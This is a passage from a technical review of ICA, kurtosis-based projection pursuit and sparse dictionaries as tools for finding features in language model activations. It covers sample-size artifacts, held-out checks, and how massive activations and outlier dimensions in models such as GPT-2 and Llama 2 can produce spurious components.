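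In their reply, Calhoun and colleagues don't dispute the other half of the argument, that FastICA can separate sparse maps that are not quite independent. They say ICA researchers already knew this. For language models, it means rare features that exclude each other should be recoverable, but the "dog" example shows that sparsity doesn't help when one feature implies another.

Daubechies and colleagues ran ICA on real brain recordings of people looking at faces, houses, shoes and other kinds of pictures, which produce heavily overlapping patterns of activity. ICA returned one component that followed the viewing task as a whole, rather than separating the kinds of picture. When they ran it on each kind separately, the maps differed, and FastICA's maps could be used to identify what people had seen with 82 percent accuracy.

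### How far independence can be relaxed

*Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) studies which assumptions weaker than independence still determine the directions. In one example, each source is sᵢ = τηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and τ is a positive factor shared by all the sources. A language model's activations would behave like this if some tokens made all the features stronger together. The sources are uncorrelated but not independent, since a large magnitude in one suggests a large τ, and so large magnitudes in the others.

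We can work out what this does to a kurtosis search. If ηᵢ has excess kurtosis kᵢ and E[τ²] = 1, the projection onto a unit vector u in source coordinates has

excess kurtosis = 3(E[τ⁴] − 1) + E[τ⁴] × (u₁⁴k₁ + … + uₙ⁴kₙ)

The first term is the same in every direction, and the second is the score for independent sources multiplied by a constant, so the peaks stay where they were. But if the ηᵢ are Gaussian, the second term is zero and every direction is equally heavy-tailed, as with the pentagon. If τ² is then 0.2 on half of the tokens and 1.8 on the other half, the excess kurtosis is 1.92 in every direction, even though there are no special directions to find.

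If the sources are independent, every entry that involves two or more different sources is zero in their cumulant tables of all orders. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that these entries need to be zero in only one table, of any order from three up, to determine the directions, as long as at most one source has a zero cumulant of that order. In a fourth-order table, the entries for pairs of squares, such as s₁²s₂², can also be nonzero, and the directions are still unique if the sum of the entries for sⱼ²sᵢ² over all i is different for each source j.

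*Beyond independent component analysis* finds the limit of this approach. Sources are pairwise mean independent if knowing the value of one never changes the expected value of another. For almost all distributions, this condition is enough to identify the directions. If the expected value of even one source can depend on one other source, the cumulant tables generally fit more than one set of directions. The exceptional distributions matter because fourth-order cumulants can identify pairwise mean independent sources only if the sources all have different kurtoses, and two on/off features that are equally common have the same kurtosis.

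These results are of limited help with on/off features. Two uncorrelated on/off features are already independent, so the weaker condition only allows dependence among three or more features. A parent feature and its child are correlated, so they violate every version of the condition.

Ordinary ICA may also return the wrong directions when the sources are only mean independent. Suppose two features have values spread evenly over a square with its corners on the axes. For any value of one feature, the values of the other are symmetric around zero, so the features are mean independent. But the excess kurtosis is −0.6 along the axes and −1.2 at 45 degrees to them, where the coordinates are fully independent, so ICA returns the 45-degree directions. *Beyond independent component analysis* describes the true directions as local maxima of the ICA objective it studies, the sum of squared cumulants,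 but in this example they are a minimum.

The paper's own algorithm searches directly for mean independent sources, and it did better than ICA in simulations with strongly dependent sources. But it failed with 25 random starts in five dimensions, and the number of starts it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² in n dimensions, so it isn't practical for a language model.

### Features with several dimensions

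Some features may not have a single direction. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies sources that form independent groups. Sources within a group can depend on each other in any way, so without further assumptions we can at best identify the subspace each group occupies.

For example, suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with the 1 percent of tokens that mention a day at those points and all other tokens at the centre. The excess kurtosis is then 1.5/0.01 − 3 = 147 in every direction of the plane, compared with 95 for an equally common on/off feature. A kurtosis search would therefore find the plane easily, but the two axes it returned would be arbitrary.

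We can detect this by comparing components in pairs. If y₁ and y₂ are components with mean zero and variance 1, the average of y₁²y₂² is 1 when they are independent. For two perpendicular axes in the weekday plane it is 50, because both components are zero on tokens that don't mention a day. For "labrador" and "dog but not labrador" it is about 0.01. A value far above 1 suggests that the two components may belong to one larger feature, although a shared scale factor like τ also raises it.

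In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers arrange information in such subspaces. They trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes that ran in parallel. Each token combined the five outputs into a single number from 0 to 431, and the model saw only that number. To predict the next token, it had to track the state of each process, which takes two dimensions. Representing each process in its own plane therefore takes 10 dimensions, while representing all combinations of states jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

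After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 135 for the joint representation. The main model had only 120 dimensions in its residual stream, but larger models with 480 gave similar results. The researchers found each process's subspace by varying that process's outputs while keeping the others fixed. During training, the first two principal components of each subspace became nearly perpendicular to those of the other subspaces.

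The models tended toward this arrangement even when it made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so separate planes could no longer hold all the useful information. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later. In another experiment, the processes influenced each other, and the models again represented each one in its own part of the representation. A search for independent subspaces might miss the planes in that case, because the processes' states are correlated and whitening would distort the angles between the planes.

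This is good evidence that networks can have features with several dimensions, but it comes from artificial data, and the researchers knew which processes to vary. They say that finding such subspaces without labels will need new tools.

### What a sparse dictionary does with other data

The theorems about sparse dictionaries assume that the data are sparse combinations of features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) drops this assumption and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimizes the usual sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, if each activation gets the best possible nonnegative code.

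One result limits which pairs of features can appear together in a dictionary. Let θ be the angle between the columns of features i and j, and let cⱼ be the coefficient of j minus its mean, divided by its mean, so that cⱼ is −1 whenever j is off. At a local optimum, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of cⱼ on the inputs where i is off, inclusive.

Independent on/off features that are off at least half of the time satisfy this condition at any angle between their columns. When i is off, j is sometimes off, with cⱼ = −1, and sometimes on, with cⱼ of at least 1. But if i is "dog" and j is "labrador", j is always off when i is off, so cⱼ is −1 every time. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two columns must be identical. A feature that is on only when another is on therefore can't appear as a separate feature in an optimal dictionary. Absorption avoids the problem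 by replacing "dog" with "dog but not labrador".

Leaving the child feature out of the dictionary doesn't help. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", an optimal "dog" column must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two true directions are perpendicular.

Dorrell also shows that if the dictionary can be as large as we like, there is an optimal one in which each activation uses at most one column. This is because, when an activation uses two different columns, a new column that points straight at it can give the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty, as in absorption. The number of columns needed depends on how many different directions the activations lie in, measured from a central point that the method also learns. The weekday example would need seven, one for each day. But if two features have continuously varying strengths, their combinations lie in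 infinitely many directions, so a larger dictionary can always split them further. The number of features in a large SAE is therefore poor evidence of how many the network has.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of web text used in training. So the training objective would produce this SAE's lack of parent and child pairs whether or not GPT-2 represents hierarchies. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so passing the test doesn't show that the dictionary is optimal.

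The same SAE did violate the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a feature for French loanwords was on whenever a feature for words like "as" was, which made the loanword feature the parent. The two features satisfied the condition on English text, so whether features form a hierarchy can depend on the text researchers use to collect activations.

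## How much data does it take before the winning direction is real?

Comon's theorem assumes unlimited data, but a search uses n activations in d dimensions and returns the direction that scores best on them. When d is in the hundreds or thousands, some directions score well by chance, even if the data are pure noise.

### Typical directions and the best direction

Diaconis and Freedman's 1984 result that most projections are nearly Gaussian concerns directions drawn at random. The projection of an activation z onto a random unit vector is |z| times the cosine of the angle between them, and in d dimensions this cosine is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/d. If n activations are nearly perpendicular to each other, their cosines are nearly independent. If they also have about the same length, their projections resemble n independent draws from one Gaussian. *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical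 Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) derives explicit bounds on the difference from a Gaussian for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

This argument doesn't assume that the data are a sum of independent features, so Liu and Han's finding that random directions in language models give nearly Gaussian projections is weak evidence that the models have such features. If the activations differ in length, the projections instead follow a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, which *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024) describes as the typical form. Such a mixture has positive excess kurtosis in every direction, as in the earlier example where all the sources shared a factor τ, so zero excess kurtosis is not always the right baseline.

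A search can pick out atypical directions. *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data* (Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) cites a result of Pires and Branco that when d is at least n − 1, we can choose any arrangement of n points and find a two-dimensional projection of the data that reproduces it, apart from shifting and stretching. The one-dimensional case takes only linear algebra. After we subtract the mean, n activations in general position give n − 1 independent equations for the d entries of the projection vector. Since d is at least n − 1, we can solve them for any target values that add up to zero.

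When d is at least n − 1, whitening places the activations at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. The shape is the same for any data, whether text, brain scans or random numbers, so ICA can't use it to find features.

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied larger samples as well. They took Gaussian data without any structure and let d and n grow together:

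- If d/n grows without limit, the search can find projections that approximate any distribution.
- If d/n approaches a positive constant, it can find some non-Gaussian distributions but not all.
- If d/n approaches zero, all projections are approximately Gaussian.

For the middle case, Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, derive bounds on which distributions are possible. Bickel and colleagues show that a search limited to sparse projections, which use only a few coordinates, finds only Gaussians in such data. That restriction makes sense for MLP neurons, but it would exclude most features in the residual stream, where they may lie along any direction.

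A million tokens from GPT-2 Small give d/n = 0.0008, which is closest to the last case. But these results are about the cumulative distribution, where each token has a weight of one millionth no matter how extreme its value is. A single token can affect the kurtosis much more.

### Aiming at a single token

Take any token from a whitened sample of Gaussian data, call its activation z, and project all the activations onto the unit vector u = z/|z|. The token's own projection is z·z/|z| = |z|, so it adds

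|z|⁴/n

to the average fourth power. The other tokens had no influence on the choice of direction, so they contribute about 3, as Gaussian data should. The excess kurtosis along u is therefore about |z|⁴/n. Since |z|² is the sum of d squared coordinates that each average 1, it is close to d, and the false excess kurtosis is about d²/n.

With one million tokens, this excess kurtosis is 768²/1,000,000 = 0.59 for GPT-2 Small and 2,304²/1,000,000 = 5.3 for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. With 100,000 tokens, the values are 5.9 and 53. These values are for a typical token, and a search can find a higher one by choosing the longest activation. Among a million Gaussian activations in 768 dimensions, the longest has |z|² of about 970, which raises the excess kurtosis from 0.59 to 0.94. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) make the same calculation in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled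 Projection Pursuit*. In their test with 256 dimensions, the direction of the largest observation had a sample kurtosis of 88, although the true excess kurtosis was 0.

These values are comparable to those of real features. In the earlier example of superposition in 768 dimensions, the excess kurtosis along a feature's own direction was 12.7. A direction aimed at one token of pure noise in a sample of 50,000 tokens gives 11.8.

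Real activations can raise the score of a direction aimed at a single token more than Gaussian ones do. Whitening fixes only the average of |z|², at d. If one token has ten times that value, as the extreme tokens in transformers may, a direction aimed at it scores 59 instead of 0.59. Duplicated text also raises the score. If a passage appears ten times in the sample, each of its tokens has ten identical activations, and a direction aimed at them scores about 5.9.

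A search that reaches such a direction tends to stay there. In the cubic version of FastICA, the chosen token adds a vector of length d²/n along u to the update, while sampling error from the other tokens adds a vector of length roughly √(6d/n) in other directions. For a million tokens in 768 dimensions, these lengths are 0.59 and 0.07, so the update turns the direction by only about 7 degrees. Every token in the sample creates such a false solution.

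The log-cosh contrast is much less sensitive to single tokens than excess kurtosis is. For one direction chosen in advance, the excess kurtosis of n = 1 million Gaussian values has a standard error of √(24/n), or 0.005. Pointing the direction at a single token in d = 768 dimensions shifts the excess kurtosis by about 120 standard errors. The same token adds only 0.00003 to the average of log cosh. It also takes up a share d/n of the variance, so the other tokens spread slightly less, which lowers the average by 0.0002. The total change is about 2.5 standard errors, over a thousand times smaller than the change that an isolated feature on 1 percent of tokens would cause.

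In their textbook with Juha Karhunen, Hyvärinen and Oja recommend kurtosis only for sources with negative kurtosis and data without outliers. They show that the influence of a distant observation depends on how fast y·g(y) grows, where g is the derivative of the contrast. This product grows like y⁴ for kurtosis and like |y| for log cosh, and it stays bounded for a third contrast, −exp(−y²/2). But no contrast of this type protects completely against outliers, because a distant observation almost perpendicular to the current direction can still pull that direction away.

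### Spikes and bumps in brain recordings

Brain researchers call this problem overlearning. ICA returns a signal that is nearly flat except for one sharp spike. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) attributes the spikes to too few samples or too much noise. A spike in one of 1,000 samples has an excess kurtosis of 995, the same as a real feature that is on for one token in a thousand.

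Hyvärinen and Oja demonstrated the effect with artificial signals hidden in 500 mixtures. When they used PCA to reduce the mixtures to three dimensions, ICA recovered the signals. With 50 dimensions, it recovered them with more noise. When they reduced the dimensions too little, it produced spikes. They then smoothed the mixtures with a moving average over about ten time steps and again kept 50 dimensions. ICA recovered none of the signals, and its outputs contained broad bumps.

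Bumps appear because smoothing makes neighbouring samples similar. An output can't jump at a single sample, and the recording contains fewer independent observations than its length suggests. Särelä and Vigário found both artifacts in magnetoencephalograms, which record the brain's magnetic fields. They argue that bumps are the more serious problem when a signal's power falls with frequency f as 1/f, and that the strict ICA model can't solve this problem.

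Tokens in the same document share a topic and much of their context, so a million tokens from a thousand documents probably contain less independent information than a million tokens from a million documents. A direction that singles out one document would be the equivalent of a bump. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents should reduce the risk of finding such a direction.

The usual remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before running ICA. Keeping 256 principal components of Gemma-2-2B's activations would lower the false kurtosis for a million Gaussian samples from 5.3 to 0.07. But Hyvärinen and Oja warn that PCA may also remove true sources. *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis* (Sebek, Bortel and Sovka, 2018) tests another way to remove muscle signals from short recordings of the brain's electrical activity with many channels. The method projects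 each recording into several smaller subspaces, runs ICA in each to remove the muscle signals, and then combines the results. It removed these signals better than existing ICA methods.

### False clusters and the size of the search

Projection pursuit can also look for the lowest kurtosis, because two well-separated groups of equal size have strongly negative excess kurtosis. The minimum is −2, which requires half of the projected values to equal one number and half to equal another. Grozavescu and Girolami studied this search for data with a signal in an r-dimensional subspace and independent Gaussian noise in the other d − r dimensions.

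They prove that if n is even and d − r is at least n − 1, some direction in the noise has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2. To construct it, we can assign +1 to any half of the observations and −1 to the rest, then solve the linear equations for a direction that produces those values. This direction is perpendicular to the signal, and its true excess kurtosis is 0. If r is at most n − 2, then almost surely no direction within the signal subspace reaches −2. A search over all the dimensions will therefore select an arbitrary split of the noise over the real groups.

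With more data, the exact split disappears but shallower false minima remain. Grozavescu and Girolami searched pure Gaussian data with 4 to 252 dimensions and 400 to 25,600 samples. When not near the limit of −2, the lowest excess kurtosis was about −6.36√(d/n). Their theory guarantees only a much shallower minimum, and logarithmic growth with d fits the data almost as well as square-root growth. The table compares this formula with simpler ways of choosing a direction. Its third row extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

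| Choice of direction in one million samples of Gaussian noise | Excess kurtosis, 768 dimensions | Excess kurtosis, 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One direction chosen in advance | typically within 0.005 of 0 | typically within 0.005 of 0 |
| Coordinate axis with the highest kurtosis | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Direction with the lowest kurtosis | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Direction of one typical sample | 0.59 | 5.3 |

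If the signal subspace is known, searching only within it avoids the false minima in the noise. The subspace still contains the true optimum if the signal's excess kurtosis is negative and we want the lowest value, or positive and we want the highest, because mixing in independent Gaussian noise only moves the true value closer to zero. The sampling error then depends on the dimension of the subspace. In Grozavescu and Girolami's simulations, the largest error in the sample kurtosis grew roughly in proportion to d when searching all d dimensions, but did not depend on d when searching a fixed four-dimensional subspace.

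A transformer's weights sometimes provide a suitable subspace without any data. For example, each attention head in GPT-2 Small computes its values from a 64-dimensional projection of the residual stream. Searching only those dimensions would lower the false kurtosis for a million Gaussian samples from 0.59 to 0.004, but would find only features that can affect that head's values.

When we don't know the subspace, we can estimate it with PCA, but this adds a source of error. Suppose the distance between two groups is proportional to a signal strength S. For a weak signal, the extra variance grows like S² and the kurtosis like S⁴. Sampling error is about √(d/n) for the covariance and √(r/n) for a kurtosis search in r dimensions, up to constants and logarithms. Equating signal and error gives the strengths at which each method starts to work:

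PCA: S ≈ (d/n)^(1/4)

kurtosis search in the known subspace: S ≈ (r/n)^(1/8)

For fixed r, the ratio of the second threshold to the first should therefore grow as (n/d²)^(1/8). Grozavescu and Girolami measured an exponent of 0.156, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.118 to 0.174, which includes 1/8. The number of search dimensions, r, had a larger effect than predicted. Raising it from 2 to 32 should increase the required strength by a factor of 1.4, but the measured exponent of 0.325 corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. The crossover point between the methods also varied by two orders of magnitude between set-ups, so these results don't give a usable sample size for language models.

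### Finding a true direction from a random start

A search can also miss a non-Gaussian direction that exists. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) studies whitened data that are Gaussian in every direction except one. FastICA starts from a random vector, whose cosine with the non-Gaussian direction is typically only about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.036 when d = 768.

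A rough calculation for cubic FastICA shows how much data it needs from there. With unlimited data, an update turns a cosine w into kw³ before rescaling, where k is the excess kurtosis along the true direction. Starting from w = 1/√d, the signal in the update is k/d^(3/2). With n samples, random errors in the other coordinates have a combined length of about √(d/n), apart from a constant. The signal is larger than the error when

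n > d⁴/k²

Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA with a smooth contrast, such as log cosh, needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find the direction in one step. The table compares this with other methods, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples needed | In 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search with unlimited computing power | d | 768 |
| Smoothed gradient method with kurtosis | d² | 590,000 |
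| Ordinary stochastic gradient method | d³ | 453 million |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 348 billion |

The stochastic gradient method processes one sample at a time, as in neural network training. Smoothing averages its objective over directions far from the current one, which makes a weak signal easier to detect. Ricci and colleagues cite theoretical results that efficient algorithms need at least about d² samples, so the smoothed method is close to the best possible. In their simulations, FastICA with d² samples stayed no better aligned with the true direction than a random vector. It improved slowly and erratically with slightly more than d³ samples, and found the direction within a few steps with d⁴.

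Smoothing lowers the number of samples needed to d² with kurtosis, but with log cosh it is still d³. Kurtosis therefore has the better guarantee on clean data, but it is also the contrast that a single extreme token can distort most easily. Ricci and colleagues also mention a special starting point, proposed by Auddy and Yuan, that lets FastICA itself succeed with about d² samples.

Strongly non-Gaussian features should take fewer samples to find than d⁴ suggests, because the rough calculation divides by k². In 768 dimensions, an isolated feature with an excess kurtosis of 995 would need about 350,000 samples, while one with an excess kurtosis of 16, as in the superposition example, would need over a billion. Both figures leave out a constant and assume only one direction is non-Gaussian. With thousands of features, a random start is likely to be much closer to one of them.

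Ricci and colleagues found such an advantage with small patches of photographs from ImageNet. FastICA made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d². They suggest that the images' strong non-Gaussianity compensates for the algorithm's poor scaling. But the d⁴ rule still held when they gave their artificial data a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution, so heavy tails alone may not explain the difference.

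### Held-out data and Gaussian surrogates

The simplest check is to measure each direction's kurtosis on tokens that the search did not use. Suppose we draw a million Gaussian samples in 768 dimensions, search on half of them, and pick the direction that points at one sample in that half. Its excess kurtosis is about 1.2 on that half but within about 0.007 of zero on the other. A real feature should have similar kurtosis on both halves if it is active often enough.

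The halves should contain different documents, because otherwise the same artifact could appear in both through neighbouring tokens or duplicated passages. Whitening should use only the search half. It also helps to compare the held-out score with the scores of random directions, since differences in the lengths of activation vectors can give every direction positive kurtosis.

A low held-out score is less conclusive for very rare features. If a feature is on for one token in a million, a held-out half with 500,000 tokens has a 61 percent chance of containing none of them. Conversely, if we try thousands of directions and keep those with the best held-out scores, some of those scores will be high by chance, so we need a third sample or a stricter threshold.

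Held-out data can help reject a false direction, but the search still has to find the true one. Grozavescu and Girolami added up to 240 coordinates of noise to a 16-dimensional problem, which left the best possible classification unchanged. The search over all coordinates then returned directions nearly perpendicular to the signal, with held-out kurtosis near zero. With 800 held-out points, noise could still make a false direction score better than the true one. The true direction scored better with 12,800 points, but the search had never found it.

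A second check is to run the whole procedure on artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance and sample size. These runs need the same whitening, contrast, number of starting points and selection rule, which all affect the best score. If the real data were also independent Gaussian samples, their best score would exceed those of all 19 artificial runs only one time in 20. Full whitening removes the covariance, so the same artificial datasets work for every layer with the same width and sample size. If PCA first discards some dimensions, the artificial data must match the number that remain.

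This test detects overfitting to Gaussian noise, but real activations can score higher than the surrogates without having any special directions, because some activations are longer than others. A stricter surrogate keeps the length of each whitened activation and gives it a random direction, so it retains the long activations that dominate |z|⁴/n. Duembgen's method serves a similar purpose by comparing projections with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the data rather than with a single Gaussian. Refitting with other seeds can't replace these checks, because different starting points may lead to the same spike in the same sample.

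## Do outlier dimensions produce false features?

Held-out data can expose a direction that fits one odd token, but not one that responds to an oddity found in every document. The first token of a text is such an oddity in many language models, because a few coordinates of its activation are thousands of times larger than the rest. A search for heavy tails will easily find these coordinates. Coordinates that are large on nearly every token are much less of a problem, because the search responds to how values vary across tokens, not to their size.

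### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are far larger than those of other coordinates on most tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value at a few coordinates on only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, they found such values at two of the 4,096 coordinates, on the start token and on the first period or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. In GPT-2, only the start token had them. Llama 2 7B also had ten outlier dimensions by a standard definition, but neither of the coordinates with massive activations was among them.

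Recent models still have massive activations. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) found five to ten massive coordinates in each of three Llama-type models and in Qwen3 1.7B. The largest values ranged from 280 in a model with 135 million parameters to about 3,900 in one with 2.6 billion.

Such measurements depend on which tokens researchers include. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured activations at words within sentences and report maximum values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 normally puts a special start token before the text and Qwen2.5 does not, so the gap may be partly because only Qwen's spikes fell on ordinary words.

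Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute the spikes to an early layer where the MLP multiplies two projections of its input. When the input is close to a certain trigger direction, the MLP's output grows with the square of the alignment. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, which moves it toward the trigger direction. In all seven models they tested, over 98 percent of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first in a text, but rarely did so later. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single, fixed coordinate of the MLP's input in each model.

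After the spike appears, the activations of different start tokens point in almost the same direction. Layers near the end of the network cancel the spike by adding values of the opposite sign, so a search will encounter it in the middle layers but may not at the last layer.

The last layer has its own outliers. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) counted the last-layer coordinates whose typical value is among the most extreme 1 percent of all values. They found 4 to 38 in each of eight models, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

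### Kurtosis across coordinates and kurtosis across tokens

Researchers use kurtosis to study both outlier dimensions and features, but they calculate it over different samples. Coordinate kurtosis is calculated over the coordinates of a single token's activation, and it measures whether a few of them are much larger than the others. ICA instead uses the kurtosis of all the tokens' projections onto one direction.

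In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) averaged coordinate kurtosis over many tokens. They didn't subtract 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of each feature are roughly Gaussian, and so are the coordinates of their sum. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore means that something favours the coordinate axes. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, the coordinate kurtosis was far above 3, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values beyond 6.

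Either kurtosis can be high while the other is not, as these artificial examples in 768 dimensions show.

| Activations | Coordinate kurtosis | Highest excess kurtosis across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with variance 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The same noise plus 1,000 in one coordinate of every token | about 765 | 0 |
| 768 features, each on for 1 percent of tokens, in random perpendicular directions | about 3 | 95 |
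| The same features, one per coordinate | about 100 | 95 |

Rotating the activations affects only the coordinate kurtosis. A random rotation spreads one huge value over all 768 coordinates in nearly Gaussian amounts, which brings the coordinate kurtosis down to about 3. Elhage and colleagues found exactly this when they rotated real activations. But if R is the rotation, x an activation and u any direction, then

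(Ru)·(Rx) = u·x

If the activations and a direction are rotated together, each token's projection onto that direction doesn't change, so neither does the kurtosis across tokens. ICA on the rotated data finds the same components with the same scores, in rotated directions. So a researcher can't remove a misleading ICA component by rotating the activations first.

### Why outliers line up with coordinates

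Nothing in a transformer's design singles out the axes of the residual stream, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the layers' weights to match without changing what the network computes. Trained models favour these axes anyway, and Elhage and colleagues tested several explanations for this.

LayerNorm, the normalization step before each block, treats the coordinate directions slightly differently from other directions. But models trained with a version that treats all directions alike had tails at least as heavy. Rounding errors might also favour the coordinates, but rotating a trained model's weights hardly changed its loss.

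The researchers then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both performed as well as the ordinary model and had a coordinate kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. The heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their own computation when all layers shared one rotation, but only slight tails remained when every read and write had its own rotation.

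These results point to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change how it works. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but did not train a model without it.

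Later experiments made that comparison with a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Its excess coordinate kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Coordinate kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 3.2 with plain SGD, and 70 with RMSProp, which resembles Adam but averages only the squared gradients.

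Kaul and colleagues then designed OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. They also replaced softmax, the function that makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, with softmax-1, which lets a head give little attention to every token. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced the start token's coordinate kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making predictions worse. The table shows the effect of each change in the 130-million-parameter model, averaged over layers.

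| Training | Coordinate kurtosis, start token | Coordinate kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, start token | Largest value, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 |

A search for non-Gaussian directions across tokens picks up the difference between the start token and the others. With Adam and softmax, the start token's largest value was about seven times that of other tokens. Replacing only Adam with OrthoAdam raised the ratio to about ten, while replacing only softmax with softmax-1 reduced it to 1.2. In these models, outliers on ordinary tokens line up with coordinates mainly because of Adam, but the spike that ICA would find depends more on attention.

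### Which outliers mislead the search

If a coordinate equals 50 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every token, subtracting the mean leaves only the noise. Whitening also removes differences in scale between coordinates. An outlier dimension, like any other direction, can therefore score highly only if its variation across tokens is non-Gaussian.

A spike on the start token is different. Suppose that the sample consists of passages of 1,024 tokens, and that one direction has a large value on the first token of each passage and nearly the same small value on all the others. The formula for an on/off feature with p = 1/1,024 gives

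excess kurtosis = 1/(p(1−p)) − 6 = 1,024²/1,023 − 6 ≈ 1,019

This would outrank most real features. Liu and Han hand-labelled 50 randomly selected components of GPT-2 Small, and the highest excess kurtosis among them was 298.

The log-cosh contrast doesn't solve the problem. Its average is 0.031 for the spike, 0.098 for a feature active on 1 percent of tokens, and 0.375 for a Gaussian, so the spike is again the least Gaussian. Log cosh protected against directions aimed at a single token of noise only because the other tokens still had a Gaussian spread along those directions. Here the other tokens hardly vary compared with the spike.

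The spike will also pass a test on held-out text, since every document has a first token. But its excess kurtosis depends on how long researchers make the passages. For the same network, it would be 123 with passages of 128 tokens and 4,091 with passages of 4,096 tokens.

Spikes can also dominate the variance. Suppose that the ordinary values in Llama 2 7B are roughly Gaussian with a median magnitude of 0.2. Their variances then add up to about 360 over the 4,096 coordinates. The two massive values, 2,622 and −1,547, would add another

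(2,622² + 1,547²)/1,024 ≈ 9,050

if they appeared on one token in 1,024. They always appear together, so a single direction would account for 96 percent of the total variance. Reducing the data to the principal components that explain 95 percent of the variance, a common step before ICA, would then leave only the spike. Li and Subramani observed this kind of collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where very few principal components explained 90 to 95 percent of the variance.

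Random directions wouldn't be a useful baseline in such data either, because most of them would also get nearly all their variance from the spike and have excess kurtosis in the hundreds. Full whitening reduces the problem. Since the start tokens all point in almost the same direction, ICA can assign them to one component and keep the others largely free of them.

Differences in length between activations are harder to isolate, because they affect every direction. Suppose that each activation is √W·y, where y is Gaussian and W is an independent positive number that varies from token to token. Javed (2026), in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*, derives the fourth cumulant of a broader family of distributions that includes this one. This is the earlier case of a shared scale factor with Gaussian sources, so every direction has the same score:

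excess kurtosis = 3·Var(W)/E[W]²

If 1 percent of tokens are ten times as long as the rest, W is 100 for those tokens and 1 for the others. Then

E[W] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

E[W²] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99

Var(W) = 100.99 − 1.99² ≈ 97.03

excess kurtosis = 3 × 97.03/1.99² ≈ 73.5

Every direction now looks like a strong feature, and only 11 of Liu and Han's 50 labelled GPT-2 components score higher. The long tokens also make overfitting worse. In a sample of a million tokens in 768 dimensions, a direction aimed at one long token would score about 1,490.

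The directions of independent features would remain peaks, but a feature whose own excess kurtosis is 10 would now score about 330. We therefore can't compare scores between layers or models whose activations vary in length by different amounts.

### Row normalization in ICA Lens

Liu and Han's method, ICA Lens, divides each activation by its length before centering and whitening. In the example above, this cancels √W and brings the excess kurtosis of the Gaussian data close to zero. Liu and Han found that projections of these normalized activations onto random directions were nearly Gaussian. This suggests that differences in length no longer inflate the scores, but it does not show how random directions behave in the raw activations.

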